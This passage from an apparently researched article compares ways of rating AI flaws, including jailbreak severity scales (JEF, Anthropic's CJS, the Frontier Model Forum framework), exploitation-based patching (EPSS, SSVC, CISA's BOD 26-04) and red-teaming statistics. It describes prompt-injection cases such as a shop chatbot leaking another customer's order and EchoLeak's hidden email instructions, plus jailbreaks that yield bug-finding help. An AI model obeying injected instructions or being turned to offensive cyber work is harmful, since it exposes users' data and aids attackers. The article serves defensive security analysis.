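|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
| Models | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Retargetability | 2 of 3 subjects | 0.667 | 0.3 | 0.200 |
| Fidelity | 80% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.240 |

The contributions add up to 0.695, so the score is 6.95.

Three of the four terms are counts, which two testers with the same models should be able to reproduce. 0din measures fidelity with five standard tests that check a response for particular content. Two cover illegal drugs, and the others cover a nerve agent, anthrax, and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. To qualify for a bounty, a response must score at least 70%, or 80% on the Harry Potter test. 0din's *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that the framework started with four scoring modules and grew to seven attributes after a year of submissions, because attackers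 kept applying the same technique to new subjects.

JEF doesn't compare the output with what the attacker could get elsewhere. Getting a model to recite Harry Potter counts towards the score just as the nerve agent does, even though the attacker could borrow the book from a library. The formula can also underrate the most worrying case. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but on only one of the ten models in the example, scores 6.65, which is less than 6.95, even if that model can do dangerous things that no other model can.

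0din's closest thing to a baseline is its entry rule that a jailbreak must work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0din considers too prone to breaking content rules anyway. Scores also depend on the pool of models, which 0din caps at 31. If the seven affected models in the example came from a pool of 31, the score would fall from 6.95 to 6.24.

JEF can still be a reasonable way to rank bounty submissions, since a technique that works on many companies' models probably needs attention from more people. But it measures how well a technique defeats safeguards, and none of its standard tests involves finding software bugs, so it can't readily score Flaw B.

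### Scoring what a jailbreak adds

Two newer drafts put capability gain first, and both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and is developing it with members of Project Glasswing. Through that project, selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use Anthropic's most capable cyber model for defence. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework.

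Tom's Hardware calls the two drafts "strikingly similar" in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks.

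Each scheme rates four things. The Forum's ratings run from 0 to 3, and the top rating for capability gain on the CJS scale is 4.

| What the assessor rates | CJS, low end | CJS, high end | Forum, 0 | Forum, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
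| Breadth (Forum: capability scope) | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization (Forum: ease of deployment) | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
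| Discoverability (Forum: ease of discovery) | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or nearly as easy to find | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Anthropic separates capability gain from ease of weaponization by the kind of skill involved. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at handling language models. A jailbreak can require a very skilled prompter and still produce something that impresses a professional hacker. Capability gain also includes how reliable the output is. If a jailbroken model lists many supposed bugs and only an expert can tell which are real, the gain is smaller because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

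The Forum seems to define 0 on its capability gain scale by comparison with other tools, and 3 by comparison with the same model without safeguards. A weak model that has lost all its safeguards could fit both descriptions. The Forum holds that a jailbreak without a gain doesn't matter for its purposes, so that model presumably scores 0, but one that is only slightly better than free tools is harder to place. Anthropic's top rating avoids this problem by referring to what experts can do.

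### From four ratings to one level

On the CJS scale, the assessor rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or Informational. Otherwise the assessor adds the four ratings, and the total gives a level of Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

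Without the stopping rule, a plain sum could mistakenly give a serious rating to a well-known jailbreak that produces textbook material on the first try, because it would score highly for ease and discoverability. AIVSS has no such rule.

But the rule also makes the score jump when capability gain goes from zero to the lowest positive rating, because the other three ratings then count in full. For a public, broad and easy jailbreak, that one small judgement may matter more than all the others.

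Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding ratings can make sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. The sum would track the total danger if an extra point on any axis always multiplied the danger by the same amount. But Anthropic claims only that the scale is "logarithmic in spirit", and offers no evidence that a point of breadth raises the danger as much as a point of discoverability. So the objection to doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings applies to CJS as well as to AIVSS, though CJS at least doesn't report decimals.

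The summed level is a floor. The assessor may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One particular output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no fix that it can deploy soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk.

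The floor stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient total, but the developer can still rate the capability gain as zero.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's method groups its ratings into severity, which is how serious the jailbreak is, and likelihood, which is how easily attackers could find and use it. The Forum adds the two for a final rating from Low to Critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. The maximum should prevent publicity and ease of use from turning a trivial gain into a Critical rating.

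The Forum's labels are more accurate. CJS has "severity" in its name, but discoverability is mostly about likelihood. Discoverability rises when someone posts a technique online, even though the technique hasn't changed. CVSS leaves the equivalent factor, whether exploit code is available, out of its base score.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in many Java programs. It let a remote attacker run code on the affected machine, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it in three hypothetical examples in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw.

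The first two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could then find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives the attacker something new, and Anthropic rates it as more severe. In the third example, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, and only the tools available to everyone else differ.

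CVSS would rate these cases differently from CJS because it scores the flaw in Log4j. An unpatched server with Log4Shell is as easy to take over today as it was in 2021, and the base score is still 10.0. The CJS level measures how much the jailbreak helps someone who wants to attack that server, and today it doesn't help at all.

### Flaws A and B on the CJS scale

Flaw A, the shop chatbot's leak of another customer's order, would be CJS-0, if an assessor applied the scale at all. The attacker gets data that was otherwise out of reach, but the CJS axis is about offensive skill, and the leaked order doesn't help anyone find bugs or write exploits. Anthropic treats a somewhat similar case, a prompt that makes Claude reveal its system prompt, as entirely out of scope.

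Flaw B's level depends on facts that the original description doesn't give. If other widely available models can find the same bug, the capability gain is zero and Flaw B is also CJS-0. Anthropic uses the same distinction to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as "low-risk dual use", and finding those that they can't as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers should block.

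Suppose instead that no other tool could have found the bug, and that the bug would give an attacker control of many important systems. Capability gain could then be 4. Breadth is 0 if the technique works only for that bug, and discoverability may also be 0 if the person who found the technique tells only the developer. If the technique works on any program and is already circulating online, both ratings are high, and so is the total. Even in the narrow, confidential case, the assessor could raise the level, because a new critical bug in widely used software is the first reason Anthropic gives for doing so.

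This improves on the 0.0 from CVSS, which was the same whether the model found a trivial bug or one that nobody else could have found. But a team that used CJS to decide what to repair would ignore Flaw A, the leaked order, which CVSS rated Medium and AIVSS rated High.

### Scores that go out of date

The Log4Shell examples also show the scale's main weakness as a record, which is that a jailbreak can drop from a serious level to CJS-0 without any change to the model or its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* had already acknowledged in February 2026 that what counts as advanced capability today may become commonplace. A CJS-0 rating on the Forum's new scale may therefore mean something quite different in 2028 than in 2026.

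The developers intend the baseline to move. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, Fable 5 should be able to find and fix it too, because refusing would hinder defenders and hardly slow attackers down. That is a good argument for a moving baseline when a developer is deciding what to fix this week.

CJS is less helpful for comparing this year's jailbreaks with last year's. CVSS scores also change as exploit code appears, but the base score stays the same, so an analyst can see what changed. CJS has no fixed part, and its ratings can move in opposite directions because a technique usually becomes better known as other tools catch up with what it offers. A level could rise for a while and then drop straight to zero. An old level would be much easier to interpret if it came with a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

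This rating can also miss a series of small gains. It compares each new jailbreak with the tools available at the time, including models released since the previous jailbreak. Attackers could become far more capable over several years without any one jailbreak rating High. Capability gain measures what a single jailbreak adds, so somebody has to track the total separately.

The baseline also depends on other developers' safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated that the amount an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably varied widely. If a poorly guarded model counts as an available tool, it lowers the capability gain from jailbreaking every better guarded model of similar ability. With two equally capable models, neither jailbreak could even count as a gain, because a person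 who can jailbreak one model gains nothing by jailbreaking the other.

It isn't clear that Anthropic wants this result. Its baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it has no explicit rule about whether a model counts with its safeguards on or off. The Forum's comparison, according to Tom's Hardware, extends to the black market and to models with fewer safeguards. Attackers use whatever works, so the broader baseline is probably more accurate, though it also lets a developer benefit from its competitors' carelessness.

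### A safeguard can fail without any gain

A jailbreak rated CJS-0 has still bypassed one of the developer's safeguards. It may produce only tutorial material now, but the same technique might later work on a more dangerous request. The breadth rating might have revealed this, but it isn't included in the total because scoring stops when the gain is zero.

The Forum replies that a rating of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic, which attackers can already buy as a service. The Forum would leave such a case to the platform's usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. If the jailbreak produced a more powerful attack than those already for sale, it could receive a higher rating.

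Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 withdrawal exposed no capability unique to its most powerful models, but it trained a new classifier against the technique anyway. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Since each repair can make the model less useful, a developer has a reason to rank jailbreaks before fixing them.

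These replies are convincing about repairs but less so about evidence, because anyone who wants to know how reliable the safeguards are also needs to see the CJS-0 findings. A score of zero may also reflect what the reporter chose to try. A careful researcher has good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on something harmless, and the output then adds nothing to what existing tools provide. Before accepting a zero, the developer should try the same technique on harder tasks.

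### Finding the baseline

An assessor can't rate capability gain without knowing what attackers can already do. Some of their tools are secret, some are for sale in places an assessor may not look, and new models appear constantly. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses CJS to measure the jailbreaks that researchers submit through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. These researchers have the same problem, because they can describe a technique well without knowing whether other models would have given the same answer.

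The developers' best reply is that they can test this. Anthropic gave the tasks from the reported Fable 5 jailbreak to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Such tests are much better evidence than an assessor's impression.

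Such a test can show a lack of gain more easily than a large gain. One widely available tool that does the same job brings the rating down to zero, whereas a high rating is correct only if no such tool exists. An assessor who overlooks such a tool will rate the jailbreak too high, but this errs on the side of caution.

The comparison can go wrong in the other direction if the weaker model gets more help. Finding a bug in a large program is much harder than confirming one once someone has pointed to the right file. Anthropic doesn't explain how much guidance the other models had, so outsiders can't easily judge how close the comparison was.

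### Where the model runs, and who owns the scale

Resilient Cyber objects that the four CJS criteria leave out deployment, including which systems and data the jailbroken model can reach. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, that an incident's consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, should determine its severity, rather than the jailbreak technique alone.

Microsoft is also a founding member of the Forum and one of Anthropic's partners on CJS. These positions are compatible because a developer that discovers a jailbreak has to respond before it knows what every customer has connected to the model. CJS can give that developer a common starting point, and each customer then has to consider its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip that customer review, as they did with CVSS.

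Resilient Cyber also objects that Anthropic and the Forum's members are writing the scales that will rate their own products, and they have an interest in low ratings. It would prefer an independent home for the scales and considers AIVSS the most natural one. Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, but that doesn't remove the developers' conflict of interest. The conflict matters most for capability gain, where the developer usually has the best access to the model and may be the only party that has run the comparison. Moving the scale to another organisation wouldn't fix that by itself, because outsiders would also need the prompts, the list of models and the outputs to repeat the test. A developer may hesitate to release those while the jailbreak still works.

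## The case for patching by exposure and exploitation instead of by score

AIVSS and CJS change what a severity rating measures, but teams that use either one still fix the worst-rated flaws first. Many security practitioners think this order wastes most of a team's effort, because attackers never use most flaws, including most of the severe ones. Attackers may also be exploiting a Medium flaw while the team repairs a Critical one that nobody is attacking.

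Efficiency and coverage measure how well a patching rule selects the flaws that attackers exploit. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that are exploited, and coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule selects. Both measures are needed because fixing everything gives full coverage but very low efficiency, while fixing a single flaw already under attack gives perfect efficiency but almost no coverage.

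A common rule is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) reports that this rule selected some 35,000 CVEs. About 5% to 7% of those were exploited (the rule's efficiency), and they included about 45% to 65% of all exploited flaws (its coverage). Picking flaws at random might not be much less efficient, since FIRST estimates that 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits.

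A higher CVSS cut-off shortens the list of flaws to fix but misses most of the exploited ones. In the sample used for *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), fixing only the flaws with a CVSS score of 10 took 432 repairs and covered 14.9% of the exploited flaws. The paper's prediction model reached the same coverage with 61 repairs.

### Exploitation that has happened and exploitation that may happen

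A team that wants to prioritize patches by exploitation has two main public sources. One is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021. It lists CVEs that attackers have already exploited.

The other is EPSS, which FIRST also runs. Each day it estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public exploit code. A machine-learning model derives the weights from past attacks, whereas OWASP chose the 0.67 in AIVSS by hand. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) used 6.4 million observed exploit attempts for version 3.

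EPSS scores are learned from data, so they change when the data change. For version 4, the modellers added thousands of flaws used in ransomware and other malware. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that this unintentionally changed the amount of work a given threshold required. A company with a policy of "fix everything above 10%" would have had a different workload after the update, even if its policy stayed the same.

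In an example from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, a security officer uses EPSS to decide what to do about a flaw that has a CVSS score of 7.4 and would take engineers a lot of work to remove. EPSS gives the flaw a 1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, so the officer accepts the risk and writes down why. That is sensible if the officer checks again, since even a steady 1% would add up to about 11% over a year. But EPSS estimates the chance that anyone will exploit the flaw anywhere, which is higher than the chance of an attack on this officer's system. EPSS also doesn't cover the harm an attack would do, so 1% may be acceptable for a newsletter archive but not for patient records.

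### How well EPSS predicts

The studies that favour EPSS mostly come from people who build it. The security vendor Tenable summarises one from July 2024 by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Here are its results next to the older figures for CVSS, with the number of repairs per exploited flaw worked out from the efficiency:

| Rule | Efficiency | Coverage | Repairs per exploited flaw |
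|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above (2019) | 5–7% | 45–65% | 14–20 |
| EPSS 0.1 or above (2024) | 50% | 80% | 2 |
| EPSS 0.6 or above (2024) | 80% | about 60% | 1.25 |

The rows use data from different years, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the difference in years can't explain such a large gap. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) reflects the usual interpretation of this research, which is that EPSS significantly outperforms CVSS.

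Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable result in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC, and a research model called the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed on its monthly patch days from April to July 2024. The CVSS scores came from Microsoft, and the EPSS values were from 9 July 2024, the last of the four patch days. A security team applied SSVC by hand.

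Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue. Twelve of them had CVSS scores above 7. Nine had EPSS scores below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score, so even a lenient EPSS threshold of 0.1 would have caught only one of the 13.

CVSS caught the 12 exploited flaws by rating more than half of all 600 flaws at 7 or above. That means at least 25 repairs per exploited flaw, which is worse than the 2019 figure and would have overwhelmed a team. So many flaws tied for the highest scores that a "top 20" by CVSS contained 198 of them. EPSS put only four flaws in its three highest occupied bins, and one of the four was exploited. A team that repaired only those four would have finished quickly but missed nearly all the exploited flaws.

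Koscinski and colleagues looked at all 1,226 CVEs in CISA's catalogue at the time. They took each CVE's EPSS value at the start of every month from May 2021 until CISA listed it. Only 19.9% of the CVEs had reached 0.5 in any of those months, and 22.4% had no EPSS value before listing.

A threshold of 0.5 is harsh because exploitation is rare. A well-calibrated forecast will usually be low, and a flaw with a forecast of 0.2 is still far more likely than average to be exploited. The test also includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused. No forecast could have helped with flaws that attackers were using before anyone published them, and these flaws probably account for many of the missing values.

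The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The EPSS developers typically take the values for all CVEs on one day and count which flaws attackers exploit in the following month. A flaw under attack in January will often still be under attack in February, so a model can do well on this test by giving high scores to flaws that attackers already use. Koscinski and colleagues excluded those flaws, and every flaw in the Microsoft set was also at most about three months old. EPSS therefore seems good at identifying the flaws that attackers already use and much weaker at predicting which ones they will soon start using. It is still useful for a backlog of thousands of old flaws, but less useful for this month's flaws.

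Koscinski and colleagues also report almost no agreement beyond chance among the four systems, and only five flaws made the top 100 in all of them. CVSS rates harm and EPSS estimates the chance of an attack, so the two should often disagree, and the researchers attribute the conflict to these different aims. Averaging the scores would therefore be a mistake.

### From a score to an action

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) avoids scores altogether. The analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action. In the version that CISA designed for government and critical infrastructure, the questions are:

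- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public proof of concept, or an active attack?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

The possible actions are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Act means telling leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

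The last question, about impact on mission and well-being, can affect the decision more than known exploitation does. All 13 exploited flaws came out as Act when Koscinski and colleagues assumed a high impact, but none did when they assumed a low one, and five were only Track. SSVC is meant to allow for this difference, since the same flaw can be urgent for a hospital and trivial for a hobbyist. But someone in the organisation has to answer the question honestly for each system.

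### CISA's directive

*BOD 26-04* made this approach compulsory for US civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. CISA issued the order partly because it worries that AI will shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The urgency of a repair now depends on whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the CVE is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

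CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to determine whether its own machine is exposed. The mission question and the middle answer about exploitation are gone, so a flaw with public exploit code but no confirmed attack counts the same as one with neither.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit in a smaller table:

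| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
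| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, shows how this works. Versions before 1.3.0 have a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. If an agency runs an affected version on a public server, the machine is exposed, and a script can send the crafted web request that gives an attacker total control. The agency would have three days to fix the flaw and would have to check whether someone had already broken in.

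The deadline would be the same if the server were reachable only from inside the agency. Before CISA listed the flaw, however, the agency would have had 60 days to patch an internal server and three days to patch a public one.

The forensic check is needed because a patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that CISA's guidance recommends determining the scope within two hours of a KEV listing and producing a forensic report within 72 hours. Agencies can also change a deadline by changing the facts it depends on, for example by taking a machine off the internet.

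According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026), the directive replaces BOD 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue, and BOD 19-02, which set deadlines for internet-facing systems by severity. BOD 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws and 30 days to fix High ones. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines.

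CISA has some evidence that this approach saves work. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day patching window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. These figures come from a single agency and measure workload, not how many break-ins the new patching order prevents.

CISA also still considers severity through its question about partial or total control, which is a severity rating with two values. But it no longer assumes that severity alone should set the order of patching.

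### Where the deadlines can go wrong

The directive concentrates on machines at the edge of a network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that CISA chose this focus because intruders already inside a network mostly use stolen passwords and weak configurations, and addressing those would help more than patching internal machines.

Tenable objects to the question about automation. It analysed more than 154,000 CVEs in CISA's data and found that attackers can't automate attacks on 61% of the actively exploited ones. Tenable sells a competing way to set priorities, but its finding shows that a team shouldn't repair only the automatable flaws. The directive doesn't tell agencies to limit repairs that way, since every flaw in the catalogue has a deadline of 14 days or less.

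The dependence on the catalogue is a bigger weakness. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch. NIST's proposed Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities metric, which estimates whether attackers have already used a flaw, might help with the unlisted ones. The article also calls the guidance's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

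CISA can at least act before all the facts are known. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday, 27 October 2026, that the extent of the successful attacks was still unclear. A deadline that short is easier to defend when only a few flaws have one.

### A thinner national database

All of these methods need someone to describe each flaw, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do that for every CVE. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST had been behind since early 2024. It moved unanalysed records published before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, except for flaws in the KEV catalogue, which it has always prioritised.

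For AI software, the lack of NIST's list of affected products may matter more than the lack of a severity score. Automated scanners often rely on these lists to match a CVE to the programs installed on a machine. AI frameworks are often young open-source projects that change quickly, and many will probably fall outside NIST's priority groups, so an organisation could be running a vulnerable one without its scanner detecting it. EPSS also uses the vendor, the description and the CVSS metrics, so it may have less information to use when a CVE record is incomplete.

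NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can request an analysis, but they first have to know that a flaw matters, and users of a little-known AI tool may not learn this until the first attack.

This is both a problem for the directive's approach and an argument for it. CISA still answers its three questions for every CVE, so an agency can set a deadline for patching a flaw that NIST has never scored, if the agency knows it runs the affected software.

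### AI flaws with no record of attacks

Patching by exploitation suits Langflow because its flaw was ordinary. The software had a version number, and the flaw had a CVE, a patch and an attack that defenders could recognise. It also had a CVSS score of 9.8, so a team patching by severity would have found it just as quickly. Much of the software around AI models is similar, and the case for patching by exploitation applies to it almost unchanged.

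Flaws in a model's behaviour differ in that they may have no CVE. Flaw A would normally not have one, because the leaky chatbot is the shop's own service and not a product that others install. Without a CVE, the flaw would have no EPSS value, could not enter the KEV catalogue, and would have none of the answers that CISA publishes.

The shop can still answer the questions itself. The chatbot is publicly exposed, a script can send it messages, and the attacker gains partial control, so the directive's table gives the shop 14 days to fix the flaw, which seems about right. But the answer on known exploitation is "no" only because nobody keeps a catalogue of attacks on this shop, and the shop would learn more from its own chat logs.

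Prompt injection has no complete patch, so the best repair the shop can make within those 14 days is outside the model. If the order system checks which customer is logged in and refuses to return anyone else's orders, the injection may still work, but it can't expose other customers' orders.

Flaw B, the bug-finding jailbreak, scored 0.0 under CVSS. But CERT/CC's definition of partial impact includes limited control over the behaviour of the vulnerable software, which a jailbreak gives an attacker. The table therefore sets a deadline of 14 days if the attacker can automate the jailbreak and 60 days if not.

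However, nearly every jailbreak of a public model would get one of those two deadlines. The model is always exposed, the jailbreak is never in the catalogue, and the control is usually partial, so only the automation question can distinguish one jailbreak from another. The decision table doesn't account for whether the model found a trivial bug or a catastrophic one, a difference that the CJS severity rating was designed to measure.

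Agents that run code are a harder case, because a prompt injection could give an attacker total control of one. CERT/CC's definition counts a sufficiently low chance of total control as only partial. This handles unreliable attacks more naturally than AIVSS does, but the definition sets no threshold for how low the chance must be, and an attacker who can automate attempts may not mind if most fail.

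EPSS is the part of this approach that transfers least well to AI systems. It works because defenders have recorded millions of attacks on ordinary software in a form that a model can learn from. A malicious prompt can be worded in endless ways and may look like any other message. No comparable public record of attacks on AI models exists, though the companies that run the models could start one from their own logs.

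### Microsoft's severity bar

Microsoft's security response centre, by contrast, rates AI flaws by the harm an attack could do, regardless of whether anyone has tried it. Under its published severity classification for AI systems, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the flaw is Important, the next level down. Complaints about harmful content go through a separate process. Microsoft generally fixes Critical and Important flaws in a security update and considers milder ones for a later version.

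Flaw A would be Critical under this rule, because the other customer loses data without doing anything. The same leak had a CVSS rating of Medium. Flaw B harms no other user of the model, so the classification barely applies to it.

The best argument for a severity-score threshold is that it lets teams act before anyone is attacked. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant known as EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak the recipient's data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and fixed it on its own servers, with no known attacks on customers, so a team that waited for evidence of exploitation would have had no reason to hurry.

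Microsoft is also in a different position from the agencies that CISA supervises. Efficiency matters so much to an agency because it has to install other companies' patches on thousands of machines and can't keep up. A company that runs an AI service can repair a flaw once for all its customers, and it probably has far fewer findings to sort. Making twenty repairs for each flaw that attackers would have used may be reasonable for a list of forty findings but unreasonable for one of 35,000.

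A severity bar with only a few levels can't rank the flaws above the cutoff for patching, and it leaves the ones below open, where an attacker may be able to combine them. Microsoft could use evidence of attacks to address both problems. It could start with the Critical flaws that appear in its logs and move a Moderate one up when someone begins to exploit it. Leaving a flaw open because there are no known attacks is riskier, since attacks on a new kind of flaw may go unrecorded.

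## The case that release needs evidence about the whole system

AIVSS, CJS and CISA's deadlines all sort known flaws. A developer who releases a model also makes a claim about undiscovered flaws, because attackers will look for those too. Many safety researchers therefore want release decisions to depend on evidence about the whole system. They think better scoring won't help, because a list of scored findings is the wrong kind of evidence.

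### What a clean list is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that its system has a 50% chance of containing a High flaw. Testers then find nothing above Medium. The chance that a High flaw remains depends on how likely the search was to catch one, even if the list of findings and scores is the same. If the search would have caught a High flaw nine times out of ten, the chance drops to about 9%. If it would have caught one only two times out of ten, the chance drops only to about 44%.

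Developers rarely know how likely their testing was to find a flaw, and the number of hours spent is a poor substitute for knowing. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day of its release. All three were security companies that stood to gain from the claim, and two of them obtained only instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are publicly available. Even so, 5,000 hours of testing had not made GPT-5 hard to jailbreak.

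### Flaws that combine

Scoring the flaws that testers do find doesn't produce a rating for the system either. FIRST's procedure for scoring a chain of flaws works only if an analyst has noticed that the flaws connect. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing access privileges, gives two examples in a commentary for SC Media.

In 2023, one flaw in Cisco's software (CVE-2023-20198) let an outsider create a highly privileged local account. Another (CVE-2023-20273) let the holder of that account become root, the user with complete control of the machine, and install a lasting implant. The second flaw had a severity score of 7.2, which Greene considers accurate, but a defender couldn't tell from the score that the flaw completed a takeover.

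The account flaw in this pair was obviously serious by itself, and fixing it would have closed the route, so PaperCut's 2026 pair is a better example. One flaw let attackers skip the login, and the other let them load code unsafely. Neither was enough for an attacker's purposes, but together they let anyone who could reach the server run code on it.

No simple arithmetic on the scores would catch this. Taking the highest score understates the PaperCut pair. Adding scores makes ten unrelated flaws at 4.0 look worse than a single 9.8. Averaging is worse still, because fixing the mildest flaw would raise the average. An analyst with ten findings has 45 pairs to consider, which may be why OWASP leaves it to a committee to turn scored findings into a system rating.

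Flaw A, the shop chatbot's leaked order, is arguably a chain too. The leak requires both an injection that changes the chatbot's requests and an order system that fulfills any request from the chatbot, and either alone does little harm.

### A thousand failed attacks

Testers can make a clean result more informative by reporting how many attempts they made. Suppose they try 1,000 times to break a safeguard and fail every time. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability of 1,000 failures is (1 − p)^1000. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only success rates above about 0.3%.

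At a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The 0.3% figure is the highest rate that fits the result, not the most likely, and the true rate may be zero. But someone who started by treating every possible rate as equally likely would still put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

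The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.
- Testers draw their attempts from the same range of attacks that real attackers use.
- Testers recognise every success.
- The system doesn't change after the test.

An adaptive attacker breaks the first two. The attacker studies each refusal, changes the prompt and tries again, so the chance of success rises with practice. The attacker also drops what fails and builds on what nearly worked, which leads to attempts outside the range the testers sampled. The 0.3% limit then no longer applies.

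### The cost of breaking a safeguard

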